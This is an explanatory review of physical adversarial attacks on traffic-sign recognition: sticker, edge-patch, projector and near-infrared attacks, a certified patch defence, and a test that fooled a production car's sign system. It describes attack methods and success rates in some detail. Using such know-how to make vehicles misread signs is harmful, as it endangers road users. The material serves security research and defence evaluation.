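Distance alone can erase a faint pattern. Suppose a perturbation makes neighbouring pixels alternately 8 levels lighter and 8 levels darker, like a chessboard. From twice as far away, each pixel covers an area that used to fill four, and the two lighter and two darker values average out to no change. Moving the camera sideways by half a pixel has the same effect. A broad area that is 8 levels darker would survive both changes, but PGD does not favour broad areas, because it computes its gradients for one fixed grid of pixels. Eykholt and colleagues add that a camera may not register a very faint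 change, and that printers reproduce some colours badly.

An L∞ attack also changes background pixels, which an attacker at the roadside can't control. An octagonal stop sign fills about 83% of the smallest square around it. If the crop leaves a margin of a tenth of the sign's width on each side, the sign covers only about 58% of the picture, and the rest of the perturbation falls on trees, sky or buildings. If the loss is equally sensitive to every pixel, restricting the perturbation to the sign removes about 42% of the predicted rise in loss.

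### Stop signs at two distances

Kurakin and colleagues had found that some adversarial photographs still fool a network after being printed and rephotographed. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected that such tests used a single close-up photo, whereas a car's camera captures a sign from many positions. They altered 100 cropped photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, and photographed A4 prints of them from two distances. They used FGSM with a perturbation limit of 51/255, the basic iterative method, and L-BFGS, an older method that penalises the perturbation's size instead of capping it.

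| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Basic iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved detection at half a metre but made almost no difference at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only from a small range of distances and would make the right decision most of the time.

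That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The detector missed 72% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres, which left few correct detections for an attack to prevent. An A4 sheet at that distance also looks about as large as a full-sized stop sign from five or six metres, which is very close for a moving car.

A smaller test, with 30 signs altered to fool a sign classifier, gave the opposite result for FGSM. Detection fell from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres, although 7% is only two prints. Lu and colleagues suggest that these perturbations were coarser and so easier to make out from further away. A printed perturbation may work best at a particular distance, which a norm limit doesn't determine.

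### Limits for a physical attack

Eykholt and colleagues designed their attack to work from many viewpoints at once. It looks for the perturbation that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + N(δ) + average over i of J(θ, xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y\*)

The mask M is 1 on chosen parts of the sign and 0 everywhere else, so the background can't change. N(δ) grows when the perturbation uses colours that a printer can't reproduce. The images xᵢ show the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and Tᵢ fits the same perturbation to the sign in each image. As before, y\* is the label the attacker wants.

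Averaging over views, often called expectation over transformation, changes which patterns the search selects. A fine pattern that lowers the loss by 3 in one view and has no effect in nine others lowers it by 0.3 on average. A coarse pattern that lowers the loss by 1 in every view has more than three times the average effect, but PGD on the first view alone would have selected the fine pattern.

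The first term penalises size with a weight λ but sets no maximum. Suppose there are only two labels and two networks. For a perturbation of size s, the loss for the attacker's label is 4e^(−s) on the first network and 4e^(−s/3) on the second, which is more robust. With a hard limit of 3, the wrong label reaches a probability of 82% on the first network and 23% on the second, so only the first fails. With no limit and λ = 0.1, the total is lowest at sizes of 3.7 and 7.8, where the probabilities are about 90% and 74%. Both networks then fail, and the success rates alone would make them look equally weak, even though the perturbation on the second is about twice as large.

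A penalty with a large enough weight works much like a hard limit. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, wanted their changes to speed-limit signs to look like natural wear, so they penalised colour heavily enough that in practice only shades of grey remained. They did not penalise perturbations below a certain size, because very faint ones might disappear when enlarged to the size of a real sign.

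### Stickers, crops and detectors

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which made LISA-CNN output "speed limit 45" from all 15 test positions, up to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The stickers also succeeded in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 mph. A similar set of stickers made for GTSRB-CNN succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

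Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied to an early version of this work in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the team's pictures and videos. Both found every altered sign in the published pictures, and they detected altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. But the stickers had been computed for a classifier, so this showed only that they didn't carry over to these two detectors. Lu and colleagues cautioned that detectors might not be immune. Two months later, three of the four researchers reported the first examples that fooled detectors, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017).

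They also objected that cropping a sign tightly and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector's boxes are often off-centre. Eykholt and colleagues later repeated their sticker test with partly random crops. The stickers produced the intended label less often than before, but still did so 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The two classifiers gave the stop sign a wrong label, intended or not, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

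### Eight networks and a moving camera

Pavlitska and colleagues attacked eight architectures on both datasets. Three were designed for traffic signs: LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and a network with a spatial transformer, a module that can straighten and rescale the image before classification. Each of the eight faced an inconspicuous attack, which favours grey marks that resemble dirt or graffiti, and a visible attack, which can use any colour.

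In tests on image files, the LISA-CNN classifier trained on American signs labelled the inconspicuously altered stop sign "speed limit 45" with 95% confidence. Among the general-purpose networks, ResNet18 also gave the wrong label, but with only 31% confidence, and both attacks failed against MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2.

The team then printed the altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. They report this test only for the three sign networks. The table shows how often each network returned the attacker's label.

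| Architecture | Training data | Inconspicuous attack | Visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | LISA | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | LISA | 52.01% | 61.0% |
| Spatial transformer | LISA | 0% | 0% |
| LISA-CNN | GTSRB | 1.71% | 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | GTSRB | 2.71% | 4.62% |
| Spatial transformer | GTSRB | 0% | 100% |

LISA-CNN trained on LISA is the easiest target in the table. The architecture is only part of the reason, since the same architecture trained on German signs (GTSRB) gave the attacker's label 1.71% of the time under the inconspicuous attack. Pavlitska and colleagues attribute the weakness to LISA's small size. LISA's smaller number of classes may also matter, and so may the choice of target, which had to differ because GTSRB has no 45 sign. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on a wider range of models because the standard baselines are so easy to attack.

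Success on a file was a poor guide to success on paper. The spatial-transformer network trained on LISA labelled both altered files "45", with confidences of 89% and almost 100%, but never did so in front of the camera. The perturbations were nearly invisible, which may be why they failed in print. (The paper says that three of the four printed attacks on this architecture worked, but its results table shows only one.)

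### An edge patch compared with PGD

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, restrict the perturbation to a thin ring along the edge of the sign, leaving the number or symbol in the middle untouched. They compared it with PGD at ε = 0.1 on image files of Chinese signs. The two attacks fooled a ResNet18 about equally often, but the edge patch had higher structural similarity (SSIM, 0.93 against 0.78) and a smaller average pixel error (6.3 against 10.4).

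The comparison favors the edge patch. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about 26/255, three times the usual limit, and PGD might have succeeded with a smaller one. The ring covers under 10% of the picture on average, so most of the windows that SSIM compares are unchanged. Ji and colleagues leave tests with human viewers to future work.

The study printed only the edge patches, so it can't show how PGD perturbations would have performed when printed. Photographed from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, the prints fooled GTSRB-CNN 78.3% of the time and three networks they weren't designed for between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time. Success fell as the distance grew. The printed patches were the ones that had transferred best between networks as image files, which probably raised the rates.

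### Patterns made of light

PGD can work on a physical object if its projection step keeps the changes physically possible. In *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan cast PGD patterns onto objects with an ordinary projector. After each step, the algorithm maps the result back to an image the projector can produce on that surface, and a norm limit bounds the change in the camera's picture.

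Gnanasambandam and colleagues ran 64 targeted attacks on four household objects, and 31 succeeded. The norm made little difference, with 15 successes out of 32 under L∞ and 16 out of 32 under L2. Results varied much more by object, with all 16 attacks succeeding on a cardigan but only three of 16 on a teddy bear. The researchers also made a classifier read a metal stop sign as a speed limit sign, but they give no success rate for it. That attack still worked after they moved the camera and at several sensitivity settings, but it failed when the camera zoomed out too far or its sensitivity was so high that many pixels saturated. They say such an attack can't be made unnoticeable because the pattern has to be strong enough to overcome losses in the optics.

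Daylight also limits attacks that project light onto a sign. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) note that a 2,000-lumen projector can put about 2,000 lux on a square metre, compared with about 500 lux in an office and 18,000 outdoors on a sunny day. The sign's own colour is another limit, since most colours projected onto a stop sign come out reddish. In dim conditions, their projections hid a stop sign from a detector in up to 99% of frames.

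People can't see infrared light, but cameras without an infrared filter can. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), used this for a black-box attack. The table shows their outdoor results with a stationary camera at about 1,000 lux and from a moving car. The first column counts ten perturbations per aim, and the other two count video frames.

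| Aim | Standing still | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a very low one | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a very high one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign hidden from a detector | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

Bright light weakens this attack too. In simulations on GTSRB, the success rate for getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign fell from 76% in near darkness to 1% at 5,000 lux. At 1,000 lux the simulated rate was 73%, lower than the physical results in the table, so digital tests can underestimate a physical attack's success rate as well as overestimate it. The difference may be due to the larger images and longer search used in the physical tests.

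### A guarantee against one patch

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* tests PatchCleanser, a defence against patches that are limited in area but can change each pixel by any amount. PatchCleanser covers parts of the picture with 36 different masks, arranged so that at least one hides the patch wherever it is.

A patch that one of PatchCleanser's masks can cover cannot change the output if the network labels the clean picture correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. When the single masks give different labels, PatchCleanser adds each second mask in turn to the mask that produced a minority label. It accepts that label only if the label never changes, and otherwise keeps the majority label. The label from the mask that hides the patch passes this check because it stays correct whichever second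 mask is added. A wrong label fails because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label.

With ordinary training, this method certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the German test images for the two networks in the study. On the smaller network, a mask at the border produced an error rate of about 3%, while a mask over the centre produced 50% to 59% because it hid the digits or symbol. The method certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. Training on masked pictures raised the certified shares to 53.5% and 60.0%.

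The better network kept 85.7% accuracy under actual patches. The attacker computed those patches without taking the defence into account, so a better attack might lower this figure.

The guarantee covers only one small square patch, so it does not apply to sets of separate stickers, rings along the edge or patterns of light. It also covers only one image at a time, so a car approaching a sign would need a new certificate for every frame.

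### A production car

Morgulis and colleagues tested a production car's sign-recognition system on a track, without access to its model. They used their own classifiers to generate altered speed-limit signs, screened about 1,500 candidates against a different classifier and printed only the most promising.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap at 30 to 70 km/h. The team counted signs that froze the system for about a minute as successes and signs that produced no reading at all as failures. The signs had all passed heavy screening, without which the team had expected fewer than 5% to transfer. Still, the test shows that an attacker doesn't need the weights of a carmaker's model to fool its system repeatedly.

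Lovisotto and colleagues found that projections computed to fool public detectors also fooled Google's commercial Vision service, in up to 100% of cases.

### From a PGD score to a vehicle

A digital PGD test computes a new perturbation for every picture, but a physical sign carries one pattern, which has to work in all the frames a car records as it approaches. A network with zero accuracy under PGD may therefore be hard to fool with any single printed sign.

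High accuracy under PGD doesn't guarantee resistance to physical attacks either. A black sticker on a white letter can change a pixel by 200 levels, 25 times a budget of 8/255. A truly robust network would withstand a physical change that stayed within the tested budget in every frame, but most attacks that work on roads far exceed that budget. None of these studies compares PGD accuracy with road results across a range of networks, so it's unclear whether models with better PGD scores are usually safer on the road.

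A car can also combine several frames before it acts. Suppose it takes a majority vote over five frames, and an attack succeeds in each frame independently. An attack that works in 30% of frames changes the result of the vote 16% of the time, and one that works in 80% changes it 94% of the time. Voting makes weak attacks less likely to succeed and strong ones more likely.

Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same view, so they aren't independent. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' videos, the attack produced the wrong label in all but one of 163 frames, and a vote across the frames would still have given the wrong label. The printed signs fooled GTSRB-CNN trained on LISA about half the time, so the outcome there would depend on whether the errors came early or late in the approach.

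The effect of an attack also depends on the rest of the vehicle. A commercial system may check its reading of a sign against a map, but Zimmer and colleagues point out that maps can be missing or out of date, and that a car may brake if the camera and the map disagree. They reported their attack to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla and two makers of camera sensors, but tested it only on openly available models. When Morgulis and colleagues ran their test, most commercial systems recognised only speed limits, so a stop-sign result on LISA-CNN would not have applied directly to them.
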